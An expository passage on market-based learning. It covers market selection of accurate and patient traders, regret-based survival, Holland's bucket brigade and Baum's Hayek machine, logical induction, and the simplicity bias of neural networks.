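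In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner extended the idea to investors. Cootner argued that better forecasters accumulate wealth, so their forecasts influence prices more and move them closer to true values. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace this history and call the idea the market selection hypothesis. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) say it is a mistake to credit Friedman with the investors' version too, as people often do.

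The behaviour that earns the most on average may not survive, which makes the hypothesis less obvious than it sounds. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes Dutta and Radner's result that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends keep so little money in reserve that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them.

Suppose a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, and a correct bet pays double the amount staked. One bettor knows the true probability and puts 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails each round. Another believes the probability is 90% and splits their wealth 90–10. The overconfident bettor has an expected return of 16% per round, compared with 4% for the accurate one. But after 100 rounds, the accurate bettor will typically have about 7.5 times their starting wealth. The overconfident bettor will typically have less than a trillionth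 of theirs, because their high average wealth comes from a tiny chance of an enormous win.

DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that overconfident traders could thrive as a group, because a lucky few would get rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this argument holds only with an infinite number of traders. In any finite group, every overconfident trader's share of the wealth eventually goes to zero, so the group's share does too.

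### Accurate beliefs in complete markets

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works out conditions under which the hypothesis holds. The main condition is that markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible outcome. The market in the running example is complete because bettors can back either a 0 or a 1.

The traders in their theory don't have to be Kelly bettors. They can have different attitudes to risk, and they spend part of their wealth on consumption in each period. As long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. If the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each trader has a survival index:

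log₂(discount factor) − divergence of the trader's beliefs from the true probabilities.

The discount factor is the value a trader puts on consumption in the next period relative to consumption now. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits per outcome. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning that their share of consumption goes to zero.

Attitudes to risk don't affect which traders survive, because traders with different beliefs expect different futures. A trader who is sure that a sequence changes 90% of the time thinks a long-run frequency of 70% is impossible. They would give up everything they own in that future for more in the futures they consider possible. A complete market lets them make this trade, so in the long run the traders who were right hold the wealth.

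If all the discount factors are equal, the traders with the most accurate beliefs therefore survive. But patience can compensate for error. Suppose the true probability of a change is 0.9. A trader who knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.074. Another trader thinks the probability is 0.8, which lowers the index by 0.053 bits per outcome, but has a discount factor of 0.99, which brings the index to −0.067. The second trader saves enough to take over the market, and the price settles at the wrong probability, 0.8.

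### Selection by number of parameters

Blume and Easley's result on Bayesian traders who are still learning is the most relevant to simplicity. If the traders have equal discount factors and their priors all include the truth, those with fewer parameters to estimate drive out those with more.

In the running example, suppose three bettors start with equal wealth and split it between bets on 0 and 1 in proportion to their beliefs. The first is certain that the probability of a change is 0.9. The second learns this probability from the data, adding ½ to its count of changes and ½ to its count of repeats. The third uses the same method but learns separate probabilities for a change after a 0 and after a 1.

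| Bettor's probability of a change | Parameters to learn | Log loss on the sixteen bits | Final share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.9 | 0 | 6.45 | 75% |
| Learned | 1 | 8.65 | 16% |
| Learned separately after a 0 and after a 1 | 2 | 9.51 | 9% |

If the source changes nine times in ten, the gaps keep growing. After 10,000 bits, the bettor who was right from the start will typically be about 75 times as rich as the one with one parameter and about 3,000 times as rich as the one with two.

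A trader who has to learn k parameters from n observations falls behind one who knew their values from the start by about (k/2) log₂ n bits. So if two traders' models can fit the data equally well, but one has five parameters and the other has one, the five-parameter trader trails by about 2 log₂ 1,000, or 20 bits, after 1,000 observations. If they started with equal wealth, the five-parameter trader now has about a millionth as much as the other. This calculation ignores constants that depend on the models and priors and could change the ratio considerably. But the ratio grows with the square of n, so the constants don't affect who eventually wins.

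A gap of 20 bits over 1,000 observations is only 0.02 bits per observation, and both traders' predictions converge on the truth. Blume and Easley point out that comparing average performance over time would therefore miss the difference. The difference matters in a market because gains and losses compound.

The preference for fewer parameters applies only among traders whose models include the truth. Suppose the trader with one parameter has a slightly wrong model that loses 0.01 bits per observation. By the same approximation, this trader stays ahead of the one with five parameters for about 2,200 observations, then falls increasingly behind.

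Competition in a market favours learners with less left to learn, which is a different kind of simplicity from the one in an Occam prior. A bettor who starts out certain of a correct rule has nothing to estimate, so the market does not penalise the rule for having a long description.

Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gave a counterexample to one theorem in the 2006 paper. The theorem was supposed to give a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish in a complete market, allowing for learning and different discount factors. The result about the number of parameters also follows from a later argument based on regret.

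### When traders cannot make every bet

In an incomplete market, someone with accurate beliefs may have no way to bet against someone with wrong ones. Blume and Easley constructed an example with a single asset. One trader correctly expects it to double their money each period, while an optimist expects it to triple. They start with equal wealth and earn the same return. But the optimist saves more because they expect a higher return, and the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the other trader's grows by 50% each period. After ten periods, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

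Given the true return, it makes sense for the accurate trader to spend more now. If there were also a contract that paid out only when the asset tripled in value, the accurate trader could sell it to the optimist and profit from the optimist's error. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that accurate beliefs don't guarantee survival.

The number of traders can matter too. In a working paper on economies that can have infinitely many traders, Massari found cases in which traders with correct beliefs lose out, although prices still come to reflect accurate beliefs.

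### Regret and survival

Computer scientists usually judge a learner by its regret. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the outcomes. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) asked whether being no-regret is enough to survive in a complete market. Their traders all save the same fraction of their wealth, and each trader's regret is measured against the best fixed division of wealth among the outcomes, chosen with hindsight.

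For any two traders A and B,

log₂(A's wealth / B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret + log₂(A's starting wealth / B's starting wealth).

The market prices cancel out, and the equation holds after every round. A trader therefore survives only if its regret, however low, stays within a constant of every competitor's.

Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the observed frequencies will differ slightly from them by chance. With two possible outcomes, this regret averages about 0.72 bits however long the market runs. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth does almost as well. By the regret bound for mixtures, a Bayesian who starts with a million equally weighted hypotheses never falls more than 20 bits behind the informed trader.

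The best no-regret learners make no assumptions about the source, but their regret grows with the logarithm of time. After a million rounds against a trader who knows the truth, a learner that has to estimate one probability will be about 10 bits behind. That is a hundred-thousandth of a bit per round, which would normally count as excellent, yet the learner has only about a thousandth of the trader's wealth. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth will drive this learner out in the same way. Easley and colleagues also show that if two learners both have logarithmic regret, the one with the larger coefficient vanishes, which explains why Bayesians with more parameters lose.

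But if the finite list omits the truth, even by a small margin, the Bayesian converges on the closest hypothesis and its regret grows in proportion to time. Any no-regret learner then eventually drives it out of the market.

A learner that estimates the probability that a source changes can take a long time to overtake a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses omits the true value. Suppose the source changes with probability 0.9 and the closest hypothesis on the Bayesian's list is 0.89. The Bayesian loses only 0.00076 bits per observation from this error, so once it has settled on 0.89, it can stay ahead of the other learner for about 8,000 observations. But by 100,000 observations, it is nearly 70 bits behind.

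Easley and colleagues simulated a similar contest over a million rounds. The true probability was 0.7, and a Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its competitor used UCB, a standard no-regret method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth in about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but the competitor held almost all of it for most of the last 500,000. The competitor's list contained 0.7, so this wasn't a fair test of learning without assumptions. When both had the same list and it included the true probability, the Bayesian won.

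Small mistakes in updating can also ruin a Bayesian. Easley and colleagues considered a learner who has the right hypothesis but randomly gives new data slightly too much or too little weight relative to its earlier beliefs. Although the errors average out to zero, they gradually reduce the influence of old evidence. Multiplying the weight of old evidence by 0.9 in one round and 1.1 in the next leaves 99% of it, so with errors of this size, evidence typically loses half its influence after about 140 rounds. The learner's beliefs therefore never settle, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

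### Two repairs

Easley and colleagues propose two ways to make Bayesian learning less fragile. One is for a source that may switch between hypotheses on the learner's list. After the t-th update, the learner adds 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This keeps any hypothesis from becoming so improbable that its weight would take very long to recover.

In the earlier example, where a sequence alternates for 1,000 bits and then turns into fair coin tosses, the coin's weight now never falls below about one in a million, and it catches up in roughly 25 tosses instead of 1,150. Unlike the additions under constant mutation, these shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The regret therefore stays bounded with high probability if the source doesn't change, and grows only logarithmically if it changes a fixed number of times.

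The other repair is for a list that may omit the truth. The learner bets like a Bayesian but also tracks how a no-regret learner would have done. If its Bayesian bets fall far enough behind, it permanently switches to the no-regret method. The gap needed to trigger a switch grows roughly with the square root of time, so bad luck rarely causes one when the list does contain the truth.

This method's guarantee is weak by the standards of a market. Suppose the true probability of a change is 0.9, the closest of three equally weighted hypotheses assigns it 0.8, and the learner plans for a million rounds. If no bettor ever gives an outcome a probability below 0.1, the threshold formula delays the switch to the no-regret method until about round 320,000. By then the learner has lost about 17,000 bits more than that method would have. Its regret per round still goes to zero as the horizon grows,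 but a competitor who had used the no-regret method from the start would hold almost all the wealth.

### A simulated stock market

In *Stock Market Simulation and Inference Technique*, Collie, Dowe and Fitzgibbon compared explicit penalties for complexity by having traders who used them compete for money. They simulated a market for a single stock with 100 traders, who all started with equal amounts of cash and shares. Sixty of them tried to predict the price with autoregressive models, which forecast the next value as a weighted sum of the last few. Each of the sixty had to decide how many past prices to include, since a longer model fits past data better but may overfit.

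These sixty were divided equally among six methods of choosing. Four methods used a formula that combines fit with a penalty for each parameter: Akaike's criterion, a version of it corrected for small samples, the Hannan–Quinn criterion, and the BIC. The other two used minimum message length (MML). One assumed that prices follow a stationary process, whose statistical properties stay the same over time, and the other did not.

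In one simulation, the remaining forty traders traded at random. The sixty forecasters took most of the random traders' money, but none of the six methods was consistently better than the others. With little or no pattern to find, a better way of choosing models gave no clear advantage.

In the other simulation, the forty traders set their prices with a noisy autoregressive rule that used between one and eight past prices. Collie and colleagues ran this ten times with different rules and averaged the results. The MML traders did best, followed by those using the BIC, Hannan–Quinn, corrected Akaike and Akaike criteria. The differences among these four were slight. Except in small samples, their order matches their penalty per parameter, from heaviest to lightest. After about 80 rounds, the MML traders who assumed a stationary process began to lose ground to those who didn't. By about round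 200, the MML traders had almost all the wealth.

This is some evidence that a good complexity penalty can help a learner compete, but ten runs of one artificial market can't establish that in general. The result may depend on how well each method's assumptions matched the signal. For rules that used more than one past price, the simulation didn't require the process to be stationary, which may have helped the traders who didn't assume stationarity.

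Collie and colleagues caution that a trader who beats all existing methods cannot conclude that no better one exists. They cite Dowe and Korb's argument that, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, traders can rarely prove their own method superior, and economists can rarely, if ever, prove that a market is efficient.

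## Programs that trade in artificial economies and logical induction

The traders described so far bet on one item at a time and found out at once whether they were right. Many tasks instead give a reward only after a long series of steps, and the learner has to work out which steps earned it. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. One market design addresses this by having programs pay each other for their contributions. A later design, logical induction, uses a market to set probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.

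### Holland's bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described a payment scheme for learning systems made of many small rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, such as "if the road is blocked, turn left", and a number called its strength. When the conditions of several rules hold at once, each rule bids for the right to act:

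bid = c × specificity × strength,

where c is a small constant such as 1/8, and specificity is the number of details in the rule's condition. The highest bidders act, and pay their bids to the rules that set up the situation by acting just before them. When the environment pays a reward, the rules active at that moment share it.

Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, each bids an eighth of its strength, and C's action earns a reward of 50. A's payment leaves the system because no rule acted before A.

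| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After one run | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| After two runs | 80 | 85 | 155 |
| After three runs | 80.6 | 93.8 | 185.6 |

The reward reaches C in the first run, B in the second and A in the third. If the runs continue, all three strengths level off at 400, where each rule bids 50, the full value of the reward. No rule needs a record of earlier events. Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if his customers pay him at least as much as he pays his suppliers.

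Credit takes about n runs to travel back n steps. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as "going home". This rule collects part of the reward at the end and, on the next run, can pay the rule that started the plan.

Making bids increase with specificity lets a system combine general rules with exceptions. A general rule might predict that the next bit will differ from the last, while a more specific rule might predict a repeat after eight unbroken alternations. Where both apply, the exception outbids the general rule, which then doesn't have to pay for a wrong prediction. This competition favours the more detailed rule, the reverse of an Occam prior. But Holland pointed out that a general rule and its exceptions take fewer rules than a detailed rule for every case.

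In practice, Holland's systems rarely maintained stable chains of more than a few rules, according to Baum and Durdanovic (2000) in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*.

### The Hayek machine

The computer scientist Eric Baum thought that Holland's economy had the wrong rules. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996), he proposed a replacement named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that prices coordinate knowledge scattered among many people. Baum and Igor Durdanovic developed several later versions.

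The Hayek machine consists of agents, which are small computer programs with money. Only one of them controls the task at any time, and they buy control from each other at auction:

1. Each agent simulates its own actions from the current state and estimates how much the resulting state is worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions.
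3. The new owner collects any reward from the task, and then the winning bid in the next auction.

An agent profits if it buys control in one state and leaves the task in a state for which another agent will pay more. When an agent has more than ten times a set starting sum, it creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that sum from its own money, and receives about a tenth of the copy's later profits. The system deletes any agent whose money falls below the amount it started with. Every agent also pays a small tax on the number of instructions it runs.

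The machine starts with a single hand-written agent that produces random programs until one of their descendants earns a reward.

### Conserved money and property rights

Baum required that everything of value belong to some agent, that all trades be voluntary, and that one agent's payment be another's income. Under these conditions, payments between agents cancel out, so the agents' combined profit is the reward from the task minus the tax. If the existing agents accept only deals that benefit them, a newcomer can profit only by increasing the total reward. Most agents are far from rational at first, but those that make bad deals go broke.

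Baum and Durdanovic tested these requirements by violating them. When money could enter the economy from outside, for instance through externally funded new agents, the agents evolved to collect that money and stopped cooperating on the task. When a higher tax removed too much money, the population collapsed into essentially random programs.

*Compuchemical Economies* (Somers, 2010) quotes Baum's explanation that payments have to travel back along the whole chain of agents. If each payment lost 5% on the way, the first agent in a chain of 100 would receive about 0.6% of the final reward.

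An artificial economy needs property rights that let an owner keep what it has. In the Hayek machine, the current owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Some researchers had suggested choosing the winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, but an owner could then lose its property despite bidding the most. With this rule as the only change, the machine never solved a Blocks World problem with more than six blocks in the goal.

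Holland's system broke two of these rules. All the rules active when a reward arrived shared it, so a rule could profit just by being active then, even if it did harm. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, add that the system could create money out of nothing. They credit a 1987 design of Schmidhuber's as the first to conserve money.

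### Results in Blocks World

Blocks World is a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template that the learner cannot touch. The other three contain the same set of blocks in a random arrangement, and the learner can move only the top block of a stack. It has to copy the template onto the second stack and then declare that it has finished. It receives no reward for partial progress.

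Baum and Durdanovic trained the Hayek machine on small problems and gradually increased their size. In most experiments, they gave the agents a built-in function that counts how many blocks from the bottom up are already correct.

| Method | Height of the goal stacks it solved |
|---|---|
| Hayek machine with the counting function | 100 blocks almost always; 200 blocks almost 90% of the time in the best run |
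| Hayek machine without the counting function | about 50 |
| Neural network trained to evaluate positions, with the counting function | up to 8 |
| The same without the counting function | 4 |
| Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs | 4 blocks 80% of the time, 5 blocks 30% |
| Hill-climbing, which makes small changes to one program | about 4 |

The successful machine had more than 1,000 agents of three types. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the second stack, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. Each agent's bid rose with the number of correct blocks it predicted it would leave, so the auction usually chose the agent that made the most progress. Solving a 200-block problem took hundreds of agents acting in turn.

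The counting function is a large hint, since it measures progress towards the goal. Baum and Durdanovic also ran the rival methods themselves, with the technology of 2000, and their neural network took only the top five blocks of each stack as input. But the rival methods in the table had an easier version of the puzzle, in which they did not have to recognise when they had finished. A person can write a short program that solves Blocks World at any size, so the achievement was to learn a solution from rewards alone.

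Results on other puzzles were more modest. On Rubik's cube, one version learned to put about ten of the small cubes in place and then stopped improving. In Rush Hour, the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. The machine solved 15 of 40 commercial Rush Hour puzzles over several runs, but at most nine at a time, while genetic programming solved none.

### Why few researchers adopted it

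Baum and Durdanovic attributed the Hayek machine's plateau on Rubik's cube to its search for new agents. As the cube gets closer to a solution, further progress takes longer sequences of moves that leave the finished parts intact. The machine creates new programs by random construction and mutation, which are very unlikely to produce a long program that works only as a whole. If each of ten places in a program can hold any of ten instructions, a random draw has a one in ten billion chance of producing a particular program. The machine has no Occam prior, but competition can only select among the programs it generates, and its method of generating them favours short ones.

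The machine was also hard to reproduce. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that a later version evolved just five rules that solved Blocks World at any height. Kwee and colleagues built their own copy of that version. When they put the five rules in by hand, it built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems, but when it started from scratch, it typically got stuck at five blocks. They wrote that keeping the machine stable "still seems to remain an art". Since they had simplified the agents and changed the reward, the failure may not apply to the original.

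In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) describe markets as a promising approach that neural networks displaced, and argue that researchers should explore it further.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived this approach with language models in place of short programs. The agents all use the same model but have different instructions about when to act and what to do. Rich agents produce altered copies, and revised agents replace bankrupt ones.

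On a set of mathematics problems, a population based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run. The same model alone, with no limit on its role or the length of its answers, scores 51.9%. The population averaged only 43.9% over several runs, so on average the single model did better.

On financial research questions, the economy averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. The average fell to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% without the copies of successful agents, and to 26.0% without the replacements for failed agents. On this test, the supply of new agents mattered much more than the auction that chose among them.

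### Compact programs and understanding

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), Baum made the broader claim that understanding arises through Occam's razor. He argued that evolution found a compact genome whose program solves a vast number of problems. A compact program can only solve that many problems by exploiting structure they share, which lets it handle new ones too. On this view, the mind is a hierarchy of reusable modules that can quickly produce programs for unfamiliar tasks.

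The Occam bound supports part of this. A short program that solves far more problems than it could memorise is unlikely to have done so by luck, and will probably solve more problems from the same source. The Blocks World experiments also fit this pattern. The machine with over 1,000 agents solved stacks only up to a certain height, whereas the five-rule solution works at any height.

But the bound does not cover problems from a different source, and people usually expect understanding to extend to those. The bound also requires a description language fixed beforehand. Even if compactness and generalisation occur together, Baum has to argue separately that generalising in this way is all there is to understanding.

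### Probabilities for unproved statements

The second design addresses a limitation of Bayesian learners, which have to know immediately what each hypothesis implies. Suppose a hypothesis predicts a 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated this digit might reasonably give the prediction a probability of 10%. But the digit follows from the rules of arithmetic, and probability theory requires a learner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premises. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as certain of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

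In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a standard for learners who need time to work things out. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI. They acknowledge that their approach resembles the markets of Kelly bettors that reproduce Bayes's rule, but their market covers every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic.

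A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The market sets a price for each sentence every day, and the learner uses these prices as its probabilities. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. An efficiently computable trader must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

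Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true by considering every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is logically compatible with those proven so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses across all plausible worlds and all days stay below some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

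For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader has risked at most $15, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the market fails the criterion.

A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but not which one. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

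Several properties of good reasoning follow from the criterion. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketch the proof that every price converges. If a price kept rising and falling by a substantial amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similarly, if no fast method can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

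### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Their program lists all the efficiently computable traders, limits how much each can lose, combines their orders into one, and finds prices at which the combined order cannot make a significant profit.

A trader with a budget of b dollars may place its usual orders as long as it cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. If an order would risk more, the program scales it down. Past gains add to what a trader can stake, so successful traders can place larger orders.

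**The weighted sum.** The k-th trader enters on day k. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget it needs, so the program includes a copy of the trader with every whole-number budget b, and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The most that all the copies together can lose is

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × b = $2.

The program must now find prices for the combined order, but the order depends on the prices. One way to adjust each price is to add the number of shares the order would buy at the current prices, or subtract the number it would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. If orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the order buys and sells nothing, except perhaps buying at $1 or selling at $0, neither of which can make a profit.

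For example, suppose two traders have weights of 1/2 and 1/4. At a price of p, the first buys 0.9 − p shares of a sentence and the second buys 0.5 − p, where a negative number means a sale. The weighted orders cancel when p is about 0.77, which is the average of 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.9 counted twice because the first trader has twice the weight.

Continuity also handles paradoxes. Consider the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth $1; otherwise they are worth nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would profit at any price. But a trader whose orders change continuously with the price can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

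A computer can only approximate the fixed point, but it can get close enough that the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all time. If a trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget never to need scaling down. That copy's gains would grow without limit, so the combined order would eventually gain more than $1, even after we multiply those gains by the copy's tiny weight and subtract the $2 that the copies can lose. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

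The program that sets the prices in this market takes the other side of every order, so the traders never trade with each other. This exposes the program to a small possible loss.

### Position in the list

Traders near the top of the list get larger weights. Since the combined order can gain at most $1 and the copies can lose at most $2, the k-th trader with budget b cannot gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $1, this limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth.

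A trader that staked everything and doubled its money each time could therefore succeed about 12 times if it were tenth on the list and about 102 times if it were hundredth. This limit resembles the regret bound for mixtures.

If the list is in order of program length, these weights favor simplicity much more steeply than an Occam prior does. A 20-bit program comes after about a million shorter ones, so its weight is below 2^(−1,000,000) instead of 2^(−20). The proof doesn't need such extreme weights; it works with any positive weights that have a finite sum, such as 1/(k(k + 1)), and with the traders in any order. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the guarantee comes from including every candidate, and the ranking affects how long each one takes to influence the result.

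The criterion also implies a connection with simplicity that doesn't depend on the list. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price stays away from $0 and $1 in the limit, by a margin that depends on the sentence's complexity. When the sentences describe the bits of an unknown sequence, the limiting prices give every string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under Solomonoff's universal prior. The program can compute each day's prices, but the limit is incomputable, like the universal prior.

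### Betting on part of the world

A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture must assign a probability to everything that might happen, but a trader can ignore most sentences and bet only on the few it has information about.

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is a 1, and each odd-numbered bit differs from the previous odd-numbered one nine times in ten. A hypothesis that captures only the first pattern has an average log loss of 1 bit per pair, and one that captures only the second has a loss of 1.47. In a mixture of the two, nearly all the weight moves to the first hypothesis, so the learner gives each odd-numbered bit about a 50% chance of being 1. To use both patterns, it needs a third hypothesis that combines them. Ten independent partial patterns have 1,024 possible combinations. In a market, one trader can bet only on the even-numbered bits and another only on the odd-numbered ones,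 and the prices can reflect both patterns.

A trader can also correct the market without a hypothesis about which particular sentences are true. If sentences priced at 30 cents turn out to be true 80% of the time, a trader can buy whenever a price is close to 30 cents. Another might look at a sentence and its double negation, which mean the same thing, and buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

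### Limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To enforce the budgets, it has to check a trader's holdings in every plausible world, and 50 logically independent unsettled sentences allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, such worlds. Searching for prices takes further computation, and the market has to compute more than any individual trader it guards against.

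The guarantees at any particular time are weak. Someone could replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still meet the criterion, because a million days of bad prices allow only finite gains. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does better because it limits each trader's gains from the start, but the limits become enormous even for traders fairly near the top of the list. They acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor.

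Their algorithm also doesn't decide what to think about or how to act. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a later design, the boundedly rational inductive agent, which gives each decision to the highest-bidding trader. It combines the auctions of the Hayek machine with a version of the requirement that no trader can exploit the market.

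## Which functions neural networks prefer

The Hayek machine and logical induction have had little practical use. Most machine learning today relies on neural networks, which have no explicit prior over hypotheses. A network passes its input through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the loss on the training examples.

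Many neural networks have far more weights than training examples and fit those examples perfectly, as would a lookup table that stored them. Unlike the table, the networks often predict new examples well.

### Random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although no pattern linked them to the images, and then did badly on new images. When trained on the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones.

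Low capacity can't explain the networks' good predictions, even if training reaches only a small part of the functions they could compute. If that part had low capacity, training error would stay close to true error whatever the labels. But the networks fit random labels, where true error is no better than chance.

Explicit penalties for complexity don't explain why neural networks generalise either. Zhang and colleagues switched off three common safeguards against overfitting: training on altered copies of the images, penalising large weights, and randomly disabling parts of the network. The networks still predicted real labels almost as well.

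Networks can fit even mislabelled examples with little harm to their predictions. If 10% of labels are unpredictable errors, no classifier can have a true error below 10%. A classifier that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its true error is at least 10 percentage points. More data cannot close this gap, so a theory that explains good predictions by a small gap doesn't apply.

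### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues measured how test error changes as models grow and found a pattern known as double descent. Test error first followed the classical pattern, falling as the models captured more of the real structure and then rising as they overfitted. It peaked at the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point, it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

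*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases and cites later work that produced curves with any number of peaks. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that, for several methods other than deep networks, the second descent disappears if one counts effective parameters rather than all parameters.

Wilson reproduced double descent with linear models, which are simple enough for us to see how it can happen. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ stays twice w₁ and training ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The squares of these weights add up to 5, the smallest sum for any perfect fit. The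 weights 5 and 0 also fit, but their squares add up to 25.

The same holds for any linear model with more weights than examples, if training starts from zero. At the interpolation threshold, typically only one setting of the weights fits the examples exactly, and those weights may have to be huge to fit the noise. A larger model has many perfect fits, and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest weights. Belkin argues more generally that a larger class contains every fit available to a smaller one, so its smoothest fit is at least as smooth as the smaller class's.

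Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed how fitting the noise in the training data can be harmless in linear models. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that matches the noise at the training points but hardly affects predictions elsewhere.

### From random weights to functions

Other researchers have studied which functions a network computes before any training. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that random weights produce simple functions much more often than complex ones. The parameter-function map matches each setting of the weights with the function the network computes using those weights. Many settings can produce the same function, and the share that do acts as that function's prior probability.

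Researchers can measure this prior using Boolean functions, which take several bits as input and return one bit. Listing a function's outputs for every possible input, in counting order, gives a string of bits. With four inputs, the string has sixteen bits, so there are 65,536 possible functions, which are the lookup tables of the running example. The string 0101010110101010 represents the function that returns 1 when exactly one of the first and last inputs is 1.

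Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs. According to the 2023 version of the paper, they set the weights of ten-layer networks at random 100 million times and recorded how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, there would be almost no chance of any function appearing twice. Instead, as Sterkenburg reports, a function's probability roughly tracked 2^(−K), where K is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity.

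The estimate comes from the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which splits a string into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared earlier. It splits the running example into four words: 0, 1, 0101011 and 0101010. A less regular string, 0110100010111001, splits into seven. Other measures of complexity gave similar results overall, but they can rank particular functions differently. Entropy, for example, depends only on the proportions of 0s and 1s. The running example has eight of each, so it has the highest entropy possible for a function of four inputs.

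The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K and each has probability 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets the same total probability. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as those of complexity 20. A typical random network would then compute a complex function, even though each simple function would be more likely than each complex one.

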